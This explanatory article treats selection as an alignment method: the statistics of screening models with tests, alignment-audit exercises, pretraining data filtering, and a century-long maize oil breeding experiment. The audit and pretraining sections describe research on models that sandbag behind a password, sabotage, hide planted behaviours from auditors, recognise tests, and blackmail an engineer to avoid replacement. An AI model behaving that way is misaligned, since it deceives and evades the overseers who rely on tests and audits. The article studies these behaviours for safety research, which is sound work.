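Few developers could afford that for a leading model. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post written in response, describes a hypothetical in which runs cost $10 billion each and an organisation is willing to discard several of them. Suppose it can pay for three, at a base rate of 10%. With one test, there is a 45% chance that at least one model passes, and the organisation has a 22% chance of accepting an aligned model and a 22% chance of accepting a misaligned one. With both tests, the chance of accepting an aligned model is still 22%, but the chance of accepting a misaligned one falls to 2.5%. The second test is therefore very useful if the organisation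 is willing to deploy nothing, which it would have to do 75% of the time. If it deploys the last model anyway when all three fail, the deployed model has only a 24% chance of being aligned.

### When training ideas fail together

The calculations above treat each run as an independent draw with the same chance of success. A commenter on the original post objected that the successes of different training ideas are probably correlated. Alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas will work, or hard, in which case almost none will.

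This can remove the benefit of retrying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. After two failures and a pass, it is 1.2%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get one, and it will be aligned 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

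Milder correlation lowers the chance of alignment by less. If there is a 50% chance that none of the ideas work and a 50% chance that a fifth of them do, retrying until a model passes gives a 35% chance of alignment. Someone replying to the commenter agreed that testing only matters when some ideas work and others don't, but argued that it would still help if alignment were easy, because some ideas would probably still fail.

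*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* treats correlation between training runs as normal. Successive runs may differ in only a few settings, and all the ideas come from the same community, so every failure on a good test should lower the developer's estimate of the base rate. The post recommends using failures to identify and drop bad ideas rather than drawing from the same list again.

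### When tests share blind spots

Adding tests helps less when the same misaligned models pass all of them. Suppose each test still passes 10% of misaligned models, but half of these, or 5% of all misaligned models, would pass any test, perhaps because they can recognise tests. If 10% of all models are aligned, a second test raises the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 63%, instead of 90%. A third test lowers it slightly, to about 62%, because it rejects some aligned models and almost none of the remaining misaligned ones. Researchers could measure the overlap by planting a bad behaviour in a model, training the model against one detection method, and checking how much worse the other methods become at finding what remains of it.

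Tests may share the weakness that they don't look like real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easy it is to tell transcripts of automated audits from real interactions. Audits for cheating on coding tasks scored 4.6%, where a higher score means a more realistic audit. The score rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent had real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The models cheated about as often in the more realistic audits, so there was no sign that they had been behaving better because the earlier audits looked artificial. A model that deliberately hides its behaviour might react differently.

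### When training on the test is the better choice

According to the response post, keeping a test out of training is not always best. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is aligned after passing the test are the odds before the test multiplied by the test's likelihood ratio, and the training method affects both. Training on a test usually makes it a worse test, which lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also produce more aligned models, which raises the odds before the test. Training on the test is better when it increases the product of the two.

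In the example, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the odds before the test are 1 to 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the test makes every model pass, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the test becomes useless. The developer still gets the same 50% chance if that training raises the base rate from 10% to 50%, and needs one run instead of an average of 5.6. If the likelihood ratio only falls to 3, a base rate of 25% is enough to give the same chance.

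The post suggests how the base rate might rise that much. Early in training, a model may be too weak to pass a test by faking good values, and its values may still be easy to change. Rewarding signs of good values at that stage could produce good values, which might then persist as the model becomes more capable. Giving the same reward to a finished, capable model might only teach it to pass the test. The post's example starts with weak models that simply say whether they are aligned. The developer keeps one that says yes, then trains it on a curriculum that honest models learn more easily than dishonest ones. The argument depends on such a curriculum existing, and the post doesn't show how to build one.

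The response also questions how much follows from the assumption that a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, because the path of training also depends on the rest of the training objective. If the rest of the objective strongly favours misaligned models that fail the test, a small reward for passing may change little. If it favours neither kind of misaligned model by much, the same reward can be enough to push training towards the ones that pass.

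Some tests do harm whether developers use them for screening or for training. Suppose a test passes models that confess to few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with a few small flaws may admit to them and fail, while a misaligned model denies everything and passes. Misaligned models are then more likely to pass than aligned ones, so discarding the models that fail lowers the chance that a remaining model is aligned. Training on the test could also lower the base rate of aligned models.

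The algebra is sound, but neither post measures how much early training on a test raises the base rate, or how much it weakens the test. A developer who trains on every available test also has no good way to find out whether the training worked. The developer could train on some tests and hold others back, but this helps only to the extent that the held-back tests catch misalignment the others miss. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that the more robust a detector is, the more useful it is to develop methods against it, or even to train against it.

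### How accurate alignment audits are

The test in the thought experiment has known error rates. To estimate them for a real test, researchers need models whose alignment they already know, so they plant bad behaviour in some models and check whether auditors can find it in an *alignment audit*, an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Two blind exercises also included ordinary models, so they recorded false alarms as well as detections, and their results were very different.

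Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or hiding abilities during an evaluation. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password, and three performed normally but had odd, harmless habits. In 160 person-hours, the auditing team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three ordinary models. A developer who used these verdicts to choose a model would have chosen the other sandbagger, since it was the only model to pass. After another 80 hours, in which the auditors could also train the models, they had classified two of the five correctly.

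Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two ordinary ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to study the results. The auditor caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the ordinary models. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but it left this evidence out when summarising thousands of them. The task was easier than the sandbagging game because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

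Both exercises are too small to give reliable error rates. At 95% confidence, catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and flagging none out of two is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Taylor and colleagues say their own sample is too small to estimate detection rates. Showing that a test has the likelihood ratio of 99 needed at a base rate of 1% would take far more models. Even if every aligned model passed, researchers would need to test about 300 misaligned models and see every one fail.

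Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provide a larger sample but no ordinary models. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times and made ten guesses about its behaviour at the end of each run. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. For the hardest group of models, the average across tools was 22.2%.

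These figures allow an estimate of how strong such an audit could be as a selector. The estimate counts a correct guess as a detection and assumes that the investigator never raises a false alarm. At a detection rate of 58%, 42% of misaligned models still pass, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.42, or about 2.4, close to the ratio of 2 in the pessimistic case. Selection with this ratio would raise a base rate of 10% to 21%, and one of 1% to only 2.3%. At a detection rate of 22.2%, a base rate of 10% would rise to less than 13%. The calculation is rough, because an auditor might notice that something is wrong without identifying the behaviour, and because ten guesses make it easier to be right by chance.

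Knowing what to look for makes detection much easier. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an agent that designed tests for a specified behaviour distinguished models with that behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Like a developer screening for unknown misalignment, a different agent wasn't told what to look for. It had to discover a model's hidden goal, and succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when it could pool the findings of many runs.

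### Planted and natural misalignment

A test's error rates on planted behaviour may not apply to models that became misaligned by accident during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training on one behaviour may leave traces that make it easier to find than misalignment that develops more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted behaviour could also be harder to find. Their sandbagging models learned to underperform directly, without having to reason about it. A model that reasons about its strategy might reveal it to anyone reading the reasoning, or it might adapt to the audit and be harder to catch.

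The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects the results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models with planted biases, such as those about race or gender, and found that auditors succeeded more often with models that tended to state their bias openly (a correlation of 0.79). In AuditBench, models that had learned a behaviour from documents about it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to test an auditor fairly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B model.

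False-alarm rates have a similar problem because they depend on how hard the auditor pushes. Redwood Research warns that an auditor who pushes hard enough may be able to make any model look misaligned. The ordinary models in Treutlein and colleagues' exercise also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

Because tests alone are weak evidence, judgements about whether a model is aligned depend heavily in practice on estimates of the base rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The argument rests partly on what to expect before testing, given experience with earlier models and how Anthropic trained the current ones, and partly on the results of the alignment assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed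 the argument for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Changing a suspect model can be easier than deciding whether to reject it. In the sandbagging exercise, training on a single correct answer to an evaluation task restored every sandbagger's full performance on that task. The same training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they cannot detect it. They caution that models with a planted password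 may be easier to correct than models that underperform because of goals they developed on their own.

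## Filtering training data, or adding examples of the wanted behaviour

Training several models and discarding those that fail a test is expensive, so developers have good reason to raise the base rate before training starts. A language model picks up most of its knowledge and many of its habits in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict the next token across a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from the web. Developers can filter this corpus, which is selection applied to documents. They can also rewrite some documents or add new ones that show the behaviour they want.

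### What a filter does to a corpus

A document filter usually consists of a classifier, often a small language model trained on labelled examples, that scores each document, and a threshold that determines which scores lead to removal. A stricter threshold catches more harmful documents but also removes more harmless ones. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They ran two classifiers and took the higher score because they would rather lose harmless text than miss harmful text. One classifier they tried mistakenly gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for suggesting self-harm, and another flagged kindergarten Christmas worksheets as illegal activity.

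Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion show an AI system admitting that it failed at a task. A filter that keeps 90% of these documents and 0.1% of the rest leaves about 900 of them among roughly a million. Their share rises about 900-fold, but the filter has removed about 100 of them along with 99.9% of the corpus. Repeating the remaining documents can restore the corpus to its original size, but it adds no new examples.

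Developers mostly use filters to remove bad documents, which hardly changes the share of rare good ones. Suppose 1% of the corpus is bad, and a filter removes 90% of the bad documents and 5% of everything else. The table compares both filters with adding 10 million new examples.

| Treatment | Good documents | Size of corpus | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
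| Keep only what looks good | 900 | 1 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| Remove what looks bad | 950 | 942 million | 1 in 991,000 |
| Add 10 million good documents | 10,001,000 | 1.01 billion | 1 in 101 |

The new documents usually come from another language model that can describe the behaviour when asked. Describing the behaviour is often easy even for a model that rarely shows it. For example, a model that rarely admits failure can still write a story about a model that admits its failures.

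These figures are counts of documents, and a trained model does not simply repeat behaviours in proportion to how often they appear in its corpus. It can combine things it learned separately, so it may do something that no document describes. Only experiments can show how much each treatment changes the model.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Web text includes many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, in fiction and in safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave badly when its prompt describes it as an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in *midtraining*, a later stage with a larger share of high-quality text.

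Tice and colleagues trained four models. The first learned from the ordinary corpus. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining ones. The other two models learned from the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, lectures and film plots, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

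The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action was tempting because it brought the AI some benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Of the questions, 2,671 came from sources such as articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in them. The other 1,503 came from textbook material, and Tice and colleagues generated no documents for them.

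| Corpus | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

On the questions with matching documents, adding aligned examples multiplied the odds of an aligned choice by about eight, while filtering the corpus less than doubled them. Doing both gave about the same result as adding examples alone. The model trained on the ordinary corpus already made the aligned choice 55% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show whether 1% of extra text could do as much for a behaviour with a base rate of one in 10,000.

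Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data contained too few examples of AI systems in difficult situations for it to learn a clear pattern of how they behave. Its answers on a separate personality test were closer to random. The aligned documents, by contrast, often show an AI system considering a harmful action and explain why it chose a different one.

The added text modestly lowered average accuracy on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to 45%, but accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell more, from 66% to 55%. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences may be chance. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. They also tried a version that needed much less computing, in which they trained an already pretrained model on a billion more tokens, half of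 them synthetic. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen aligned examples throughout.

### Rewriting harmful text

Filtering helped somewhat in that experiment, but it can also do harm. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web corpus, then taught them to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. After this training, nearly all attempts to get harmful answers failed, whichever corpus the model had learned from. Differences appeared after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which were unrelated to safety.

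| Pretraining text | Successful attacks after the mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text that scored 0, plus rewritten text that had scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text that had scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly easier to attack. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe material and so being unprepared to respond to it. For their other versions, they used the classifier to find harmful documents and a language model to rewrite them into something useful. For example, a bare web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The most harmful documents became dialogues in which an assistant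 refuses a request and explains why, and then articles teaching the same lesson. Rewriting also makes false positives less damaging, because a harmless document flagged by mistake keeps most of its information.

Maini and colleagues also left some harmful text in the corpus and inserted a warning token throughout that text. This lowered the attack success rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the token only in fine-tuning. After training, a search procedure can check how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the token as the model writes, and drop the riskiest half.

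*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) gives further evidence that training a model on examples of what it should avoid can help. Adding toxic text to the pretraining corpus made the model's untreated output more toxic. But when toxic text made up 10% of the corpus, later methods for reducing toxicity worked better than they did on a model trained only on clean text. Timing can also matter. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that models often resisted attacks best when they were trained on safe text alone for the first 20% to 60% of pretraining and the rewritten material was added afterwards. If developers also steered the model away from unsafe text during generation, including the rewritten material from the start of pretraining worked better.

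### Whether the effect survives and spreads

After pretraining, developers teach the model to act as an assistant, a stage called *post-training*. Tice and colleagues put all four of their models through the same post-training, which included about 150,000 conversations about safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the ordinary corpus still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with aligned examples. The safety conversations mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, so post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have narrowed the gap. After post-training, the model that had seen extra misaligned examples was less misaligned than the one trained on the ordinary corpus, which fits the finding about toxic text.

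In the textbook results, the effect spread to new questions, but these had the same two-option format and covered similar risks. In other tests by Tice and colleagues, adding famous novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion worked much less well than adding the documents about high-stakes choices. The aligned examples also failed to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit in fine-tuning starts to behave badly in general.

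OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to reproduce the effect with a larger reasoning model, similar in size to o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to solve mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training. On the original two-option questions, the three models ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic tests, the ranking disappeared. In conversation, the models trained on either kind of document did as well as the third model or better, which suggests that training on documents about alignment may have mattered more than which choice the AI in them made. When the models used tools to carry out tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

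Anthropic has reported much wider effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI characters who act well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test where an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, although the added text was not about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents about a model's intended values can also change what it learns later. Two models given the same fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

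Kutasov and colleagues also compared selecting examples with changing how a model generates them. They first produced about 10,000 transcripts of an AI facing temptations similar to those in their tests, and discarded any in which it gave in. Fine-tuning on the rest reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then repeated the process with added prompt instructions that encouraged the AI to think about its ethical obligations, and removed these instructions before training. Both sets had passed the same filter, but fine-tuning on the best version of the second reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The result was similar when every set had 8,000 transcripts. Most of the first set lacked the ethical reasoning that the instructions encouraged, and filtering for good behaviour could not add it.

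Training on three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user on the user's own ethical dilemma worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of situations modelled on the test, even though the conversations were a different kind of situation. The model trained on the conversations also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report the least encouraging results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which used models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns ships' crews to trading runs, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. The largest model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both rules lead to the same choice. In tests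 where the rules conflict, it followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured the cheapest crew instead, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to it could have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that it had read about but that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Reading about the charter raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gains shrank in both models when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of the rules with general descriptions.

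Added text can therefore change behaviour well beyond its own topic, but developers cannot yet rely on this effect. It seems to be strongest when later training supports the same behaviour, as it did at Anthropic, and weakest when later training contradicts it, even in small amounts. Anthropic's documents also explained principles and characters' reasons at length, whereas OpenAI used one existing set of invented scenarios. The experiments have too little in common to show which difference matters most. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an openly speculative forum post, suggests that more capable models might recognise such documents as fabricated and come to distrust the developers who wrote them. None of these experiments tested for that.

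### When the aim is an absence

Filtering works better when developers want a model not to know something. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it to keep hazardous biology out of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. Fine-tuning a finished model to withhold such knowledge offers little protection, because others can usually undo it with a few hundred more training steps.

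O'Brien and colleagues' filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of blocked words. It flagged about 8% of the pretraining corpus. The stricter version of the filter removes every flagged document. In the other version, a classifier rechecks the flagged midtraining documents, and it cleared nearly half of them. Many of the documents that the strict version removed were therefore probably harmless, but the researchers accepted this to miss fewer dangerous ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

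They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered corpora. To measure hazardous knowledge safely, they used questions about related but less dangerous biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general abilities showed no decline. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a harmful topic.

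O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information and mixed the results into midtraining. This protected the models no better than filtering alone. It often improved their scores on the hazardous questions, possibly because the false documents still taught them enough of the field's vocabulary to guess well.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why removing documents works for hazardous biology but not for the harmful habits that Maini and colleagues studied. Detailed scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that has never seen them is unlikely to guess them. Complying with a harmful request or writing an insult takes no specialised knowledge, so a model can do either without having seen an example. The same reasoning applies to the model that rarely admits failure. Deleting every document in which an AI invents a result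 would not stop the model from inventing one, and would not teach it to say that it had failed.

Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using the removed knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

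## A century of selecting maize for oil and protein

Most of the methods described so far select once, whereas breeders select cumulatively. In 1896 C.G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels, and his successors were still doing so more than a century later. *Maize selection passes the century mark* calls the project the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants.

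### Four lines from one variety

*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the first 106 generations. Hopkins started with one variety, Burr's White, whose plants differed genetically because they had pollinated each other freely. He founded four lines from it, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. In each generation the breeders analysed kernels from individual ears and grew the next generation from the best ears, about a fifth of the total and most recently 12 out of 60.

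| Line | Average at the start, g/kg | Later average, g/kg | Response to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 47 | 224 (generation 100) | Still continuing |
| Low oil | 47 | Close to zero | None after generation 76 |
| High protein | 109 | 269 (generation 99) | Still continuing |
| Low protein | 109 | 44 (generation 70) | None after generation 76 |

After ten generations, the two oil lines differed by 47 g/kg, as much oil as the founders had contained. After 50 generations, they differed by 144 g/kg. By generation 61, the lines' averages were more extreme than those of any unselected maize.

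At generation 48 the breeders split off part of each line and selected it in the opposite direction, to test whether the lines had run out of genetic variation. If they had, selection could not have changed them in either direction. The branch from the high-oil line lost oil. Seven generations later the breeders reversed selection again in part of that branch, and its oil content rose. The branch from the low-oil line hardly changed in its first two generations but later gained oil. All the lines therefore still had genetic variation for selection to act on.

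### The breeder's equation

The breeder's equation predicts how far one generation of selection will move the average:

R = h² × S

S, the *selection differential*, is how far the chosen parents' average lies above their population's average. R, the *response*, is how far their offspring's average lies above that same population average. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variation that offspring inherit predictably. An ear may test high in oil because of genes that its offspring will predictably inherit, or because of good soil, a measurement error or a lucky combination of genes that breaks up in the next generation. Only the first cause carries over, so the offspring of exceptional parents are usually less exceptional.

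LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives an example from the high-oil line. In 1897 the average oil content was 4.78%. The 24 ears chosen for breeding averaged 5.2%, and their offspring averaged 5.1%. S was therefore 0.42 percentage points and R was 0.32, which gives a *realised heritability* (R/S) of 0.76. An estimate from one generation is noisy because the weather also changes from year to year. Dudley's figure for the first nine generations is 0.50.

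The strength of selection is easier to compare between populations when S is measured in standard deviations of the trait. This is the *selection intensity*, i. If the trait is normally distributed, keeping the top 20% gives an intensity of about 1.40, and keeping the top 5% gives 2.06. A textbook chapter, *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, uses it to rewrite the equation. An individual's *breeding value* is the part of its trait value that it passes on predictably. If σA is the standard deviation of breeding values and σP that of the measured trait, heritability is σA²/σP², and S is i × σP. Putting these into R = h² × S gives

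R = i × h × σA

The square root of heritability, h, is the correlation between the measured trait and the breeding value, so it corresponds to the selector's accuracy in the formula for the expected gain from Best-of-N. Selection intensity corresponds to the expected highest score, and σA to the spread in true quality.

The parallel with best-of-N is limited in two ways. Best-of-N returns the chosen answer itself, with all of its quality, whereas a breeder gains only what the offspring inherit. That gain is halved if the breeder chooses mothers after pollination and the fathers are a random sample. Breeders also keep several winners, which makes the selection weaker. The best of 60 ears would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average, but the best 12 would average only 1.4. In return, the next generation starts from the improved average.

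In the high-oil line, realised heritability fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88, but progress slowed much less. Oil rose by 2.2 g/kg per generation in the early period and by 1.6 g/kg per generation between generations 59 and 100. The equation implies that the chosen ears exceeded the average by roughly 20 g/kg in the later period (1.6/0.08), compared with 4.4 g/kg at first (2.2/0.50). This was possible because the ears had come to differ more from one another. As early as 1929, F.L. Winter reported that the standard deviation among ears had grown in the high lines. Heritability is genetic variation as a share of the total, so it can fall because the rest of the variation has grown. Later estimates of the high-oil line's genetic variation showed no significant change between generations 69 and 98.

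The low-oil line had the same realised heritability of 0.08 in the later period, but its average changed by only 0.1 g/kg per generation, which is indistinguishable from zero. Its ears contained so little oil that the lowest could hardly be lower than the average, so the selection differential S was almost zero and selection stopped working.

### Why selection did not quickly use up the variation

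To predict more than one generation ahead, geneticists need to know how selection changes the variation it depends on. Their standard tool is the *infinitesimal model*, which treats a trait as the sum of tiny effects from a very large number of genes. Barton (2016), in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?*, defines it as a model in which the offspring's breeding values are normally distributed around the average of their two parents' values, with a variance that does not depend on those values.

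A simulation in the LibreTexts chapter shows why this can be nearly true. A *locus* is a position in the genome, and *alleles* are the alternative versions of a gene that can occupy it. In the simulation, the average individual carries 100 alleles that increase a trait, half of the possible number. The selected parents and their offspring carry 108 on average, so the average frequency of these alleles rises from 50% to 54%. If the loci are independent, the standard deviation is about seven alleles, so the average has risen by more than one standard deviation. But the variance has fallen by less than 1%, because it depends on each allele's frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, and 0.54 × 0.46 is almost the same as 0.5 × 0.5.

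Barton tested a harder case with 3,000 loci, many of which altered each other's effects, in a population of only 100. Over 100 generations, selection moved the trait's average by about 11 genetic standard deviations. At the end, the heritable variance was only 25% lower than in a population that had not been under selection.

Real animals can behave similarly. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* (Castro, Yancoskie and colleagues, 2019) describes two lines of mice bred for long shin bones relative to body weight. After 20 generations the bones were about 13% longer, a change of roughly five standard deviations. By generation 17, the number of variable sites in the genome had fallen by about 13%. The loss was very similar in a control line bred at random, so most of it was due to the small size of the populations. Eight regions of the genome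 had changed more than the infinitesimal model can explain, so some genes did have large effects.

Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, calls the infinitesimal model practical but biologically unrealistic, since no trait depends on infinitely many genes. He defends it because its predictions usually work, including in decades of dairy cattle breeding.

### How the high-oil line left the founders' range

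Dudley reports estimates, made after 90 generations, that the high-oil and low-oil lines differ at 69 loci and that the favourable alleles (the ones for high oil) had an average frequency of 0.22 in Burr's White. Each plant has two copies of every gene, so it could carry up to 138 favourable alleles. The average founder would have had about 30, with a standard deviation of about five, and the best plant in a million would have had only about 55.

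A *gamete* (an egg or pollen cell) carries one copy of each gene. The chance that a founder's gamete had the favourable allele at all 69 loci was 0.22⁶⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶. A plant with all 138 favourable alleles would have needed two such gametes, so no single round of selection could have found such a plant in a Burr's White field of any practical size. At 60 ears per generation, the breeders would have examined only about 6,000 ears in a century.

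Repeated selection can bring favourable alleles from separate founders together in one plant, so the combination did not have to exist in the founding population. Suppose one parent carries a favourable allele at one locus and the other parent carries one at a different locus. Their offspring can inherit both. When that offspring forms gametes, *recombination* shuffles the genes it received from its two parents. If the loci are on different chromosomes and the offspring has one copy of each allele, a quarter of its gametes will carry both. By keeping the plants with more favourable alleles, breeders make each allele more frequent, and combinations that were once too rare to find become common.

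| Frequency of each favourable allele | Average number per plant, out of 138 | Chance that a gamete carries all 69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.50 | 69 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.90 | 124 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 0.99 | 137 | 1 in 2 |

Selection also works on all the loci at once. A breeder who keeps 12 plants can slightly raise the frequencies of dozens of favourable alleles in the same generation without knowing which genes are involved. In the earlier example of a behaviour with 20 features, each round fixed only one feature in a single surviving candidate.

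The calculation assumes that all loci have the same effect and starting frequency, and that they are inherited independently. None of these assumptions is exactly true. Genes close together on a chromosome recombine less often, so they tend to be inherited together. In crosses between the high and low lines, several generations of random mating reduced the heritable variance. Dudley interprets this as a sign that selection had assembled blocks of neighbouring alleles with effects in the same direction. The figure of 69 loci is also inferred from how far the lines had diverged, and it has changed as they diverged further. After 76 generations, the estimates were 54 loci and a frequency of 0.25. These would put the chance at about 3 × 10⁻³³, which is still far too small for any search of the founders to succeed.

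Genetic mapping supports the main assumption, that many genes were involved. A study described by Hill found about 50 loci affecting oil content in a cross between the high-oil and low-oil lines. None accounted for more than about 0.3 percentage points of oil, although the lines differed by 17 points.

Progress can be much faster with a different starting population and breeding programme. According to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*, Chinese breeders combined 12 inbred lines and raised oil content from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 cycles. The Illinois line took about 65 generations to reach 16%. The two programmes differed in more than their founding lines, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from them.

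### How far a closed population can go

Breeding from a few plants loses alleles by chance, even useful ones. Geneticists call this random change in allele frequencies *drift*, and they measure its strength by the *effective population size*, Ne. Ne is the number of parents at which an ideal population would lose variation as fast as the real one does. *Inbreeding in artificial selection programmes* (Robertson, 1961) describes an ideal population as one in which all parents contribute equally to an infinite pool of gametes, and the offspring come from random pairs drawn from that pool.

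Ne can differ from the number of animals or plants that breed. *Impact of selection on effective population size* gives a formula for N parents that mate in pairs:

Ne = 4N/(2 + variance in the number of offspring that become parents)

If the number of breeding offspring per parent varies only by chance, the variance is 2 and the effective population size (Ne) equals the number of parents (N). If ten pairs each leave exactly two breeding offspring, the variance is zero and the 20 parents have an Ne of 40. Selection usually lowers Ne, because relatives resemble each other and a breeder therefore tends to choose several from the same good families.

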